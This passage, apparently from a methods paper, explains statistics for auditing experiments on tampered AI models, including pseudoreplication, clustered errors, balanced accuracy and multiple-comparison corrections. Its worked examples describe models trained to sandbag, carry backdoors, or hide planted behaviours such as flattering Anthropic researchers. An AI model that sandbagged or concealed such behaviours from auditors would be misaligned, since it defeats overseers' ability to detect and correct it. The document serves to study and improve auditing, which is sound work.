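Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration of their auditing agent 896 times, but on only 56 models. The binomial formula and the Wilson interval assume that trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one trial doesn't make the outcome of another more or less likely. Sixteen runs on one model break this assumption, because an agent that succeeds on a model in one run will probably succeed on it in the next.

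The extreme case is a method with no randomness, which gives the same answer every time it is run on the same pair of models. If auditors run it ten times on one pair and the answer is right, it scores 10 out of 10, which has a binomial p-value of 1/1,024. But the ten runs count as only one trial, and a coin toss would get that trial right half the time, so the p-value should be 1/2.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of taking a morning and an afternoon blood sample from each rat. This doubles the number of blood samples, but the sample size is still the number of rats. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed published experiments in which researchers treated animals and measured the effect on their offspring. The researchers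 had counted related measurements as independent in 46% of the studies, and had clearly repeated the experiment on the right unit in only 22%. An audit experiment has a similar structure, since the experimenters tamper with a model and then measure many runs on it.

### What related runs are worth

Medical researchers face this problem when they assign treatments to whole clinics instead of individual patients. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, describe the standard correction. Suppose that the trials fall into groups of *m*, such as *m* runs on each model. The intraclass correlation, written *ρ* (rho), measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if runs on the same model are no more alike than runs on different models,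 and 1 if all runs on a model end the same way. The variance of the overall success rate is larger than it would be with independent trials by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

The 1 is the variance a verdict would contribute on its own. Each of the other *m* − 1 verdicts in its group adds a share *ρ* of that variance, because related verdicts tend to be wrong together, so their errors cancel out less. Dividing the number of trials by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would provide as much information.

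For 56 models with 16 runs each and *ρ* = 0.5, the factor is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, so the 896 runs provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. The table shows the 95% margin around the default agent's success rate of 35.5% for other values of *ρ*.

| *ρ* | Variance factor | Effective sample size | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 896 | ±3.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 358 | ±5.0 |
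| 0.5 | 8.5 | 105 | ±9.1 |
| 0.9 | 14.5 | 62 | ±11.9 |
| 1 | 16 | 56 | ±12.5 |

Adding runs on the same models soon adds little, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of models divided by *ρ*. For 56 models at *ρ* = 0.5, that limit is 112, and 16 runs per model already give an effective sample size of 105.

The correction can change a conclusion. An agent with summaries from Petri succeeded 4.6 points less often than the default agent. With 896 independent runs on each side, that gap would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, but at *ρ* = 0.5 the p-value is about 0.48. The 22.5-point lead of scaffolded text completion survives, with a p-value of about 0.001. (These figures are rough, because both configurations audited the same models and a model-by-model comparison would be more precise.)

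The Petri gap is so uncertain because the results varied widely between behaviours. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognised models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent. For models that care about animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for the default agent. Across the 14 behaviours, large gains and losses like these mostly cancelled out, so a different set of behaviours could easily have turned the average shortfall into a lead.

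### Estimating how alike the runs are

Suppose an auditing agent examines 12 pairs of models ten times each and picks the tampered model in 84 of the 120 runs, or 70%. It is right in all ten runs on six of the pairs, in nine runs on two pairs, in two runs on another two, and in one run on each of the last two.

At a rate of 70%, each pair should have 7 correct runs. The actual counts differ from this by 3 for six pairs, 2 for two pairs, 5 for two pairs and 6 for two pairs. The squares of these differences add to 184. Taking the square root and dividing by 120 gives 0.113, which is the clustered standard error of the success rate. The usual formula, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 120), gives 0.042. The true variance is therefore about (0.113 / 0.042)² = 7.3 times as large as the usual formula implies. Solving 1 + 9*ρ* = 7.3 gives *ρ* = 0.70. The 120 runs are equivalent to about 16 independent ones. *Observed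 intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* derives *ρ* from the ratio of two variances in the same way, for patients who see the same doctor.

In education research, where the groups are often seminar classes, *ρ* is usually between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Repeated runs of an AI agent tend to be much more alike. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a value of 0.39. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. The reported variances imply a *ρ* of about 0.66. At that value, four runs per task (512 in total) are equivalent to 172 independent runs, and eight runs per task (1,024 in total) are equivalent to only 182.

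Estimating *ρ* takes at least two runs per model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that adding tasks improves the estimate of how much tasks differ, while adding runs per task improves the estimate of how much runs on the same task differ. With only a dozen models, the estimate of *ρ* is very uncertain, so reporting the result for several plausible values is safer than relying on one.

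### One score per model

The simplest remedy is to reduce the runs on each model or pair to a single score and treat the scores as the data, which requires no estimate of *ρ*. In a sign test, the experimenters then leave out scores exactly at chance, count how many of the rest are better than chance, and apply the binomial formula to that count.

In the example, the agent is right in most runs on 8 of the 12 pairs. Coin tosses would do at least that well 19% of the time. A binomial test on all 120 runs would give a p-value of about 7 in a million.

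A permutation test takes into account how decisive each score is, which a sign test ignores. If the agent's choices are unrelated to the tampering, the experimenters could equally have tampered with the other model in any pair, which would have turned a score of 9 correct runs out of 10 into 1. There are 4,096 ways to make such swaps across 12 pairs, and 285 of them give a total of at least 84 correct runs, so the p-value is 285 / 4,096 = 0.070.

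Swapping the order of the two models before every run would not make the runs independent. An agent may choose one model for an irrelevant reason, such as a slightly odd writing style, and will then keep choosing that model whether it is called A or B.

Condensing the data like this usually loses little statistical power. Rutterford and colleagues cite a comparison of three tests that use one score per group with three that use every individual result. The difference in power was negligible in the scenarios it covered. Repeated runs still help, because they make each model's score more reliable.

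If several models share a planted behaviour, they may be related too. Researchers who want to know whether a tool would help with other behaviours should then use one score per behaviour, which leaves *AuditBench* with 14 scores. On the models that are easiest to audit, activation oracles beat the default agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours. If they did worse on the other six, the sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.79. (Ties among those six would lower it.)

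### Clustered standard errors and hierarchical models

A sign test shows whether a method beats chance, but not how accurate it is. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models, and had in mind benchmarks with several questions about the same text. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the usual one. Calculating a clustered standard error requires no assumption about *ρ*, the correlation between results in the same group. The calculation gives the usual standard error when results within a group are unrelated, and treats each group as a single observation when they are identical.

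For the 12 pairs, the clustered standard error gives a 95% interval of 48% to 92%, compared with 62% to 78% from the usual formula. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because the clustered formula estimates the variance from differences between groups, and there are only 12 groups. Like the usual formula, it gives an interval of zero width when every run is correct.

Bowyer and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations with groups of related questions. With little data, intervals from both the usual and the clustered standard errors contained the true accuracy too rarely. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which ignore the groups, didn't have the right coverage either. Only a hierarchical Bayesian model had the right coverage, and this held at every sample size they tried.

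A hierarchical model assumes that each group has its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. Both the overall rate and the amount of scatter are unknown. The published code draws 10,000 random combinations of the two and weights each by how well it predicts the number of successes in every group. The interval covers the middle 95% of the weighted overall rates. The calculation takes a fraction of a second. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that such a model also dampens the erratic results of groups with few questions.

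The drawback is that the model requires a starting assumption about the amount of scatter. Bowyer and colleagues chose one that gives a 63% probability to a *ρ* above 0.5. This seems reasonable for repeated runs of an agent, but it may be too pessimistic for models that are only loosely related. Their simulations also favoured the model somewhat, because they varied the distribution of overall accuracy but always drew the scatter from the distribution that the model assumes. With only a few groups, researchers should check whether a different starting assumption changes the interval much.

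A typical audit experiment has at most a few dozen models, so the best test uses one score per model, and the best interval comes from a hierarchical statistical model. Clustered standard errors are better suited to benchmarks with hundreds of groups.

### New models and new kinds of tampering

Which trials count as related depends on what the score is meant to predict. The coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* succeeded in about 19.5% of its attempts. If it attempted the same 128 tasks again, four times each, the standard error would be 1.0 percentage point, because most tasks come out the same way every time. For a new set of 128 similar tasks, which may be easier or harder, the standard error is about 3.0 points. The binomial formula gives 1.75 points, which is wrong for both purposes.

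Readers of an audit experiment usually want to know whether the method would work on more models like those tested, and whether it would work on new kinds of tampering. FGSM's perfect score in round 1 is evidence only on the first question, because all 50 pairs share one trigger. People often treat a single score as evidence on both.

The 50 pairs count as one case when judging whether FGSM can detect other kinds of tampering, because they all involve the same kind. Fifty copies of a single pair would provide nearly as much evidence on this question. Estimating how much accuracy varies between kinds of tampering requires testing at least two kinds.

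Balappanawar and colleagues also tried FGSM on a second kind of tampering. In round 2, the red team trained one of two models to resist small malicious changes to its pictures, and the blue team had to identify the model without this training. FGSM identified it correctly. But FGSM measures how easily such changes fool a model, which is exactly how the two models differed, so this success is weak evidence that FGSM can detect backdoors. Even if we count it fully, two successes on two kinds of tampering have a p-value of 1/4. As with pairs, at least five kinds are needed to reach significance at 0.05.

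*AuditBench* shows that results from one kind of model can be misleading about another. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training against disclosure and 82.6% with the stronger. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, none of the 12 tools beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points, and nine did worse. Thousands more audits of document-trained models alone would not have revealed this.

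Testing several kinds of tampering is therefore necessary, but the kinds tested are still not a random sample, because experimenters choose behaviours they can think of and know how to plant. An interval based on 14 behaviours describes how the method would do on other behaviours that similar researchers might choose. Behaviours that arise by accident could be quite different.

### Splitting a budget between models and runs

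Experimenters with a fixed budget must choose between making more models and running the auditor more often on each. If making a model costs *c* times as much as one run, the best number of runs per model is about

*m* = √(*c* × (1 − *ρ*) / *ρ*).

This is the formula that Rutterford and colleagues give for clinics and patients, rewritten in terms of *ρ*. If a model costs as much as 20 runs and *ρ* is 0.5, the best number of runs per model is √20, or between four and five. It rises to 13 if *ρ* is 0.1 and falls to one or two if *ρ* is 0.9.

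The table compares five ways to use the same budget, which is enough for 56 models with 16 runs each. It assumes that adding a model uses as much of the budget as 20 runs and that *ρ* is 0.5.

| Models | Runs per model | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 84 | 4 | 336 | 134 |
| 72 | 8 | 576 | 128 |
| 56 | 16 | 896 | 105 |
| 24 | 64 | 1,536 | 47 |

The plan with the most runs gives the least information. Choosing between four and eight runs makes little difference, so a rough guess at *ρ* is enough for planning.

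If the models already exist, the auditor should run once on every available model before repeating any. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance there. Adding questions instead of asking each one three times, then varying the prompt's wording once the questions ran out, roughly halved the error.

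When there are no more models to add, repeated runs still help, up to a limit. In an example by Miller where *ρ* is one third, a second run on each question cuts the variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against making a language model's answers less random just to get steadier scores. Reducing randomness makes repeated runs agree, but it can increase the differences between questions, which more runs cannot remove.

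Researchers can also decide during the experiment which test items are worth repeating. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software that stops repeating an item once its result is precise enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, the software avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs, and the overall conclusions were equivalent. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between repeated runs to narrow the confidence interval. On a programming benchmark, its intervals were typically about 30% narrower than those from random sampling with the same number of outputs. An audit experiment could save runs in the same way, but the experimenters would have to fix the stopping rule in advance, and saving runs would not make up for testing too few models.

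The same reasoning applies to kinds of tampering. To test whether FGSM detects backdoors in general, the red team could have used ten different triggers with five pairs each. If *ρ* is 0.5 for pairs that share a trigger, those 50 pairs would count as about 17 independent cases, compared with about two if all 50 shared a single trigger.

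## Reading a pooled accuracy when success differs by class

Ten triggers with five pairs each would test FGSM more broadly than one trigger with 50 pairs, but a single score over all 50 pairs could mislead. FGSM might pick the right model every time for some triggers and do no better than guessing for the others. Many audit experiments have similar classes of trials, such as different planted behaviours, different ways of training them in, or tampered and clean models. Pooled accuracy is the share of correct verdicts over all trials, regardless of class.

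### An average that depends on the mix

Suppose a method always picks the tampered model out of a pair when the hidden behaviour is of class A, but does no better than a coin toss when it is of class B. With 10 pairs of class A and 20 of class B, it will on average get 10 + 10 = 20 of the 30 right, or 67%. With 20 pairs of class A and 10 of class B, it will on average get 20 + 5 = 25 right, or 83%. The same method scores differently because pooled accuracy is an average of the class accuracies, weighted by the number of trials in each class, which the experimenters choose.

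The weights can also change which of two methods looks better. A second method that is right 75% of the time on both classes would score higher than the first in one experiment and lower in the other. The first method's p-value also changes, from 0.049 for 20 out of 30 to 0.0002 for 25 out of 30.

In both experiments, testing each class separately shows that the method detects class A behaviours and gives no evidence that it detects class B behaviours. The p-value for class A is 0.001 with 10 pairs and about one in a million with 20. For class B it is about 0.6 in both experiments. A reader who has the class results can also calculate the pooled accuracy for a different mix of classes. If nine out of ten hidden behaviours in real use were class B, the method would be right only 55% of the time.

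### Tampered and clean models as two classes

When an auditor labels single models, a method can score well without examining any of them. If an experiment has 24 tampered models and 6 clean ones, a method that labels every model "tampered" scores 80%. A binomial test against 50% accuracy gives a p-value of 0.0007, which correctly rules out coin tossing, even though the method can't distinguish tampered models from clean ones.

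Two separate rates expose it. The hit rate is the share of tampered models that the method flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Both are 100% here. Balanced accuracy combines them by averaging the accuracy on tampered models and the accuracy on clean ones:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2.

A method that flags models without any information about them has the same hit rate and false alarm rate on average, so its balanced accuracy averages 50% regardless of how many models it flags or the mix of classes. The table compares three methods on the same 30 models.

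| Method | Tampered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Pooled accuracy | Balanced accuracy | p-value (Fisher's test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every model | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 80% | 50% | 1 |
| Flags no model | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 | 20% | 50% | 1 |
| Flags 22 models | 20 of 24 | 2 of 6 | 80% | 75% | 0.029 |

Fisher's exact test holds the number of flags fixed, so a method that flags everything can get only one result, and its p-value is 1. The third method has the same pooled accuracy, but random flags would do as well only 3% of the time.

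Each rate also needs its own interval. For the third method, the 95% Wilson interval is 64% to 93% for the hit rate and 10% to 70% for the false alarm rate. Six clean models are too few to show whether false alarms are rare or common, and they account for most of the uncertainty in the balanced accuracy. It would have been better to split the 30 models evenly between the two kinds.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend using balanced accuracy to choose LLM judges. In one of their examples, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% contained one. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Judge B has the higher pooled accuracy, 90% against 85%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 92%. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy,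 81% against 75%.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges that ranked five models by how often they misbehaved. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranker 75% of the time, compared with 68% for pooled accuracy. Balanced accuracy did better because it carries the same information as Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. A judge's errors multiply every true difference between models by J. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6, and a true gap of 20 points will appear as 12.

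Balanced accuracy treats a missed tampered model and a false alarm as equally bad, which may not suit an auditor. It also doesn't show how likely a flag is to be correct, because that depends on how common tampering is. Suppose an auditor uses the third method from the table on 1,000 models, 10 of which have been tampered with. If the method's true rates equal the observed ones, it will flag about 8 tampered models and 330 clean ones, so only about one flag in 40 will be correct.

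### The sandbagging game by class

In the UK sandbagging audit, the auditing team got one label out of five right, and then two out of five. These scores are no evidence that the team was worse than a guesser, because coin tosses would score that low or lower 19% and 50% of the time, respectively.

Splitting the verdicts by class is more informative than pooling them. The table includes a team that accuses every model and the practice game, which used five simpler models.

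| Stage | Sandbaggers flagged | Benign models flagged | Correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 75% |
| Final game, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 25% |
| Final game, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 42% |
| Flagging every model | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 50% |

The team caught one of the two sandbaggers every time, so the pooled score fell from four out of five to one out of five entirely because of false alarms.

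The team would also have scored two out of five by flagging every model. In the second phase it flagged three, and its stated confidence that each of the other two was sandbagging was 49%, so a cutoff of 45% would have flagged all five. The rules required a confidence of at most 50% for a benign model and at least 90% for a sandbagger, and Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence to meet them.

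A correct verdict can rest on weak grounds. In the first phase, the team correctly identified Oak as a sandbagger. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, but the team was more confident that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems (92%) than on the hacking challenges (75%).

No rate in the table is precise. The Wilson interval for one hit out of two extends from 9% to 91%. Even the change from no false alarms in the practice game to three out of three in the first phase has a two-sided p-value of 0.10 under Fisher's test. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot estimate quantitative detection metrics or provide statistical guarantees".

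The team's explanation of the false alarms is stronger evidence than the number of them. One accused model was a disguised copy of a small benign model that the team had been given as a trusted reference. They found it suspicious partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. They had expected the audited models to be more capable than the reference, so incompetence looked deliberate. The distractor behaviours caused further false alarms. For example, a probe trained to recognise deception in a model's internal activity also responded to double negatives.

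According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, training a model on one correct example from a test restored a sandbagger's full performance in every case. But the training also improved some benign models, so treating any improvement as a sign of sandbagging would produce false alarms. Requiring a larger improvement would reduce false alarms but could miss some sandbaggers.

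A statistically significant difference between the classes doesn't guarantee that any cutoff will separate them well. After the game, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the sandbagging models, which sometimes disrupts the sandbagging and raises the score. On tasks where a model was sandbagging, the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score. On tasks where it performed well, the ratio averaged 1.04. The difference had a p-value of 0.018, but the ratios varied so much within each group that the method could not reliably tell sandbagged tasks from the others.

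### How unequal success rates affect the binomial formula

The binomial formula assumes that every trial has the same probability of success, which is untrue if a method does better on some classes than on others. The correct distribution is the Poisson binomial, which allows each trial its own probability. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson Binomial Distribution*, give its variance. If trial *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, and the trials are independent, the variance of the number of correct verdicts is

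the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all trials.

When success differs by class, the variance in the number of correct verdicts is never more than the binomial variance at the same average success rate. For example, if a method is always right on 10 pairs of class A and right half the time on 20 pairs of class B, class A contributes nothing to the variance because its results never change, and class B contributes 20 × 0.25 = 5. The binomial formula, with an average success rate of two thirds, gives 30 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 6.7. The true standard deviation is 2.2 verdicts instead of 2.6, so an ordinary interval for the pooled accuracy will tend to be slightly too wide.

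In the discussion of repeated runs, differences between models increased the variance because the models were a sample from a wider population, and another sample would have had different success rates. Here the classes are fixed, and a repeat of the experiment would have the same number of trials in each.

A test against pure guessing needs no correction. A method that guesses by coin toss has a success rate of one half in every class, so all trials have the same probability of success and the binomial formula is exact. The test also covers the broader hypothesis that the method is good on some classes and bad on others but averages one half. *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009) recounts the statistician's 1956 proof that, for a given average success rate, the number of successes is most spread out when all the rates are equal. Tang and Tang state that reaching a score at least one verdict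 above the average is therefore no more likely with unequal rates than with equal ones. The binomial p-value for such a score may be too large, but it won't be too small.

The pooled test can miss a method whose successes in one class cancel out its failures in another. Suppose an experiment has 15 pairs in which the tampered model has a backdoor that makes it easier to fool, and 15 in which the tampering makes it harder to fool. A method that always names the more easily fooled model will be right on all of the first 15 and wrong on all of the others. It scores 15 out of 30, which is what guessing would average, and the pooled p-value is 0.57. Its results don't vary, since every *p*ᵢ is either 0 or 1. By class, it scores 15 out of 15 and 0 out of 15, and guessing would produce a score that extreme in a given class only about once in 16,000 attempts. The method responds strongly to both kinds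 of tampering, but its answers are useless until the auditor knows which kind to expect.

Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, give a similar example from psychology. They simulated 50 people whose responses to an experiment varied around zero, some positive and some negative. A test of the average response found no significant effect. Tests of each person separately found a significant response in 32 of the 50, when chance alone would produce two or three.

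### *AuditBench* by behaviour and training method

All 56 models in *AuditBench* have been tampered with, so its success rates are hit rates for naming the right behaviour, and there is no false alarm rate to compare them with. The models still fall into classes, because Sheshadri and colleagues varied both the behaviour and the training. The agent ran equally often on every model, so the pooled rates weight the 14 behaviours equally.

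The agent did slightly worse overall with Petri's summaries, but that result hides a large gain on models that defer to users (41 of 64 runs against 17) and a large loss on models that care about animal welfare (37 against 60). The table shows what the comparison would be in a benchmark with only these two behaviours.

| Mix of models | With Petri's summaries | Default agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two deferential models for each animal-welfare model | 62% | 49% |
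| Equal numbers | 61% | 60% |
| Two animal-welfare models for each deferential model | 60% | 71% |

Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these two behaviours as examples, so the mix of behaviours will usually matter less than it does here. The 64 runs for each behaviour also come from only four models, so they are weaker evidence than 64 independent runs would be. Even if the summaries had helped on all four deferential models, a two-sided sign test with one score per model would give p = 0.125.

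The run records explain the pattern. Petri's long conversations with a model can reveal deference that a single question often misses. But its standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and an agent that had read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as the default agent, so it missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

How the models were trained mattered even more. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against disclosing it. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%. A benchmark containing only the first kind of model would therefore show a success rate more than twice as high as one containing only the second.

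Training also changed which tools helped. The next table gives the average effect of five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity, compared with the default agent.

| How the models learned the behaviour | Training against disclosure | Average effect of the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
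| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Each class has 14 models, so the average effect over all 56 is within half a point of zero. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that the tools make no difference. Gaps of three or four points on 14 models could be luck, but the results give no reason to expect the gain in the first row to carry over to the others. Sheshadri and colleagues had also developed their tools on 12 models with the weaker training, which may have favoured models trained that way.

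A tool with a middling average can still be the best choice for a particular behaviour. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The default agent rarely detected this, and none of the five internal tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, which makes the model write the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another. The models wrote messages from users who mentioned working at Anthropic, and the agent then checked whether the models treated such users differently.

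Auditors of a real model don't know which class it belongs to, so they can't look up the best tool for it. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future models will resemble most. A tool's accuracy on its weakest class therefore deserves as much attention as its average accuracy.

### What five trials per class can support

With five pairs in a class, only a perfect score is significant for that class (p = 0.031); four out of five gives p = 0.19. A method with a true accuracy of 80% gets all five right only 33% of the time, and one with 90% does so 59% of the time, so a non-significant result in a class is very weak evidence that the method fails there. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at 57% to 100% for five out of five and 38% to 96% for four out of five.

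It is also hard to show that two classes differ. Even five out of five on one class against two out of five on another gives a two-sided p-value of 0.17 on Fisher's test. With five trials each, the scores must differ by at least four, such as five against one, to reach significance.

Experimenters who want to know whether the method works on each class therefore need more trials per class. Detecting a true accuracy of 80% with at least 80% power takes 18 pairs per class, or 90 pairs for five classes. If they only want to know whether the method detects anything, they can spread a few dozen pairs over many classes and test the pooled score.

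A significant pooled score supports only the claim that the method beats chance on at least one class. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, made this argument about brain scans, where researchers often averaged a classifier's accuracy over several people. The classifier is trained separately for each person, so its true accuracy is never below chance, and a few people whose scans carry information are enough to raise the average. An average significantly above 50% therefore doesn't show that the effect is typical of people in general, as researchers often assumed. The average is even less informative for auditing methods, because a fixed method can do worse than chance on some classes.

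### How many classes the method works on

Counting the classes with a significant score can overstate or understate how many classes a method works on. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) criticises this kind of counting in research that compares algorithms on many datasets. If an algorithm is no better than its rival on any of 100 independent datasets, it will still appear significantly better on at least one of them 99.4% of the time. With ten classes of five pairs, a method that only guesses has a 27% chance of a perfect score on at least one class. (A later section covers the further problems caused by singling out that class afterwards.) However, a method that works moderately well on every class may not reach significance on any.

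A better approach tests whether the method works on at least one class, then at least two, and so on, until a test fails. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) describes the rule, which Benjamini and Heller published in 2008. To test for at least *r* classes, one ignores the *r* − 1 classes with the smallest p-values and tests the others jointly. When all classes have the same number of pairs, the joint test can be an ordinary binomial test on the remaining verdicts.

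Suppose a method scores 5, 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2 on six classes of five pairs. The total is 24 out of 30 (p = 0.0007), so it works on at least one class. Without the best class, it has 19 out of 25 (p = 0.007), so it works on at least two. Without the best two, it has 14 out of 20 (p = 0.058), and the procedure stops. The rule is valid because, if the method works on only two classes and guesses on the other four, removing the two best scores leaves a total no higher than the total from the four guessing classes.

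| Scores on six classes of five pairs | Total | Classes significant on their own | Classes on which the method works, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 30 of 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 24 of 30 | 0 | 4 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 | 24 of 30 | 4 | 2 |

The second and third methods have the same pooled accuracy. The second method's result isn't significant for any single class, but its results support the broader claim. They don't show which four classes it works on, because its scores are the same for all six. For this reason, Dror and colleagues treat counting the datasets where a method succeeds and identifying those datasets as separate questions.

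The binomial version requires the classes to be independent. For related datasets, Dror and colleagues recommend a stricter version, which starts by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of classes. With six classes of five pairs, the smallest possible product is 6 × 0.031 = 0.19, so the stricter version could never support any claim.

These tests concern only the classes in the experiment. Prevalence inference goes further and estimates the share of all such classes on which the method works. Allefeld and colleagues base their estimate on the lowest class score. If the method works on a share *g* of all classes, a randomly chosen class will reach that score with a probability of at most *g* + (1 − *g*) × *p*, where *p* is the p-value of the lowest score. For *N* classes to reach it, this must happen *N* times. Setting the result equal to 0.05 and solving for *g* gives a lower limit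 with 95% confidence:

*g* = (0.05^(1/*N*) − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

If a method scores five out of five on each of six classes, the lower limit on the share of classes it works on is 59%. If it scores four out of five on each, the limit is 52%. For the method with two scores of 2, the formula gives a negative number, so the result supports no claim. More trials per class would hardly improve the 59% limit, because even infinitely many perfect trials on six classes would raise it only to 61%. With 14 classes, the number of behaviours in *AuditBench*, the limit could reach 81%.

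Ince and colleagues instead start from the number of classes that pass a separate test. Their method needs only a valid test for each unit, and the units can be neural networks as well as people, according to *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*. If four of six classes have perfect scores, and a guesser would get a perfect score 1 time in 32, the best estimate of the prevalence (the share of classes with a real effect) is (4/6 − 1/32) / (1 − 1/32) = 66%. If all shares were equally likely beforehand, the central 95% probability interval runs from about 27% to 90%.

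The two approaches give very different results for the method that scored four out of five on every class. The first gives a lower limit of 52%, while the second gives a best estimate of zero because no class passed. Ince and colleagues state that they estimate how often a class would pass the test used, which also depends on the test's power. With five trials per class that power is low, so their estimate can fall far below the share of classes on which the method works. Both approaches treat the classes as a random sample, but experimenters rarely choose planted behaviours at random.

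## Allowing for the number of methods and variants tried

In round 1, the blue team tried five auditing methods, some in several versions. The more methods a team tries, the more likely it is that at least one will score well by luck. A p-value calculated for the best method alone is not adjusted for this.

### How the best of several guessers comes to look good

A method that guesses gets at least 11 of 15 pairs right with probability 0.059, so it falls short with probability 0.941. If three methods guess independently, all three fall short with probability 0.941³ = 0.833. At least one therefore reaches 11 with probability 0.167. For *K* independent methods, each with probability *p* of reaching a given score, the probability that at least one reaches it is

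1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If a team tries ten useless methods on 15 pairs, the probability that at least one method gets 11 or more correct is 0.46.

| Guessing methods tried | Chance that at least one gets 11 of 15 | Average top score, 15 trials | Average top score, 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 17% | 61% | 56% |
| 10 | 46% | 70% | 61% |
| 14 | 57% | 72% | 62% |
| 50 | 95% | 78% | 66% |

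Choosing the best-scoring method also exaggerates its accuracy, even when the method works. If ten independent methods each have a true accuracy of 60% and are each tested on 15 pairs, the top score averages about 79%.

### What belongs in the count

Balappanawar and colleagues report 14 accuracies for round 1: one for the crosscoder, two for integrated gradients, two for Gaussian noising, one for MELBO and eight for FGSM. The eight FGSM results come from two choices of target, each run with four colour-channel settings.

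The count should also include any version that the team would have reported if it had scored better. The blue team describes trying several versions of the crosscoder, with three training objectives and with the models' internal activity recorded at different points, sometimes several at once. It also compared the crosscoder's effect on the output for different picture categories, and found that "truck" gave the clearest signal. If the team had picked the best-scoring of ten categories, and all ten were independent guesses, the best would have got at least 9 of 15 right 97% of the time. The fourth hint was a good reason to look at trucks anyway, so this choice probably had a much smaller effect.

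For integrated gradients, the team also tried clustering the pixel scores, but gave up because the settings needed adjusting for each pair. It also tried averaging over many reference images, which helped little. The direction of a rule can be a choice too. If the team decided to name the model with the higher error only after seeing which direction matched the answers, the two-sided p-value of 0.12 applies.

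Settings that the team combined into one verdict do not add to the number of variants tried. FGSM, for example, used 15 strengths of pixel change, but the team added up the results for all 15 before naming a model. If a team instead adjusts a method on each pair until it gives the known right answer, no correction can make the score valid.

### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of results. Dividing the threshold by that number is equivalent, so with 14 results a p-value must be below 0.05 / 14 ≈ 0.0036. The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are related.

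| Results counted | p-value needed | Correct needed out of 15 | Correct needed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 12 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 13 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 13 | 35 |
| 14 | 0.0036 | 14 | 35 |
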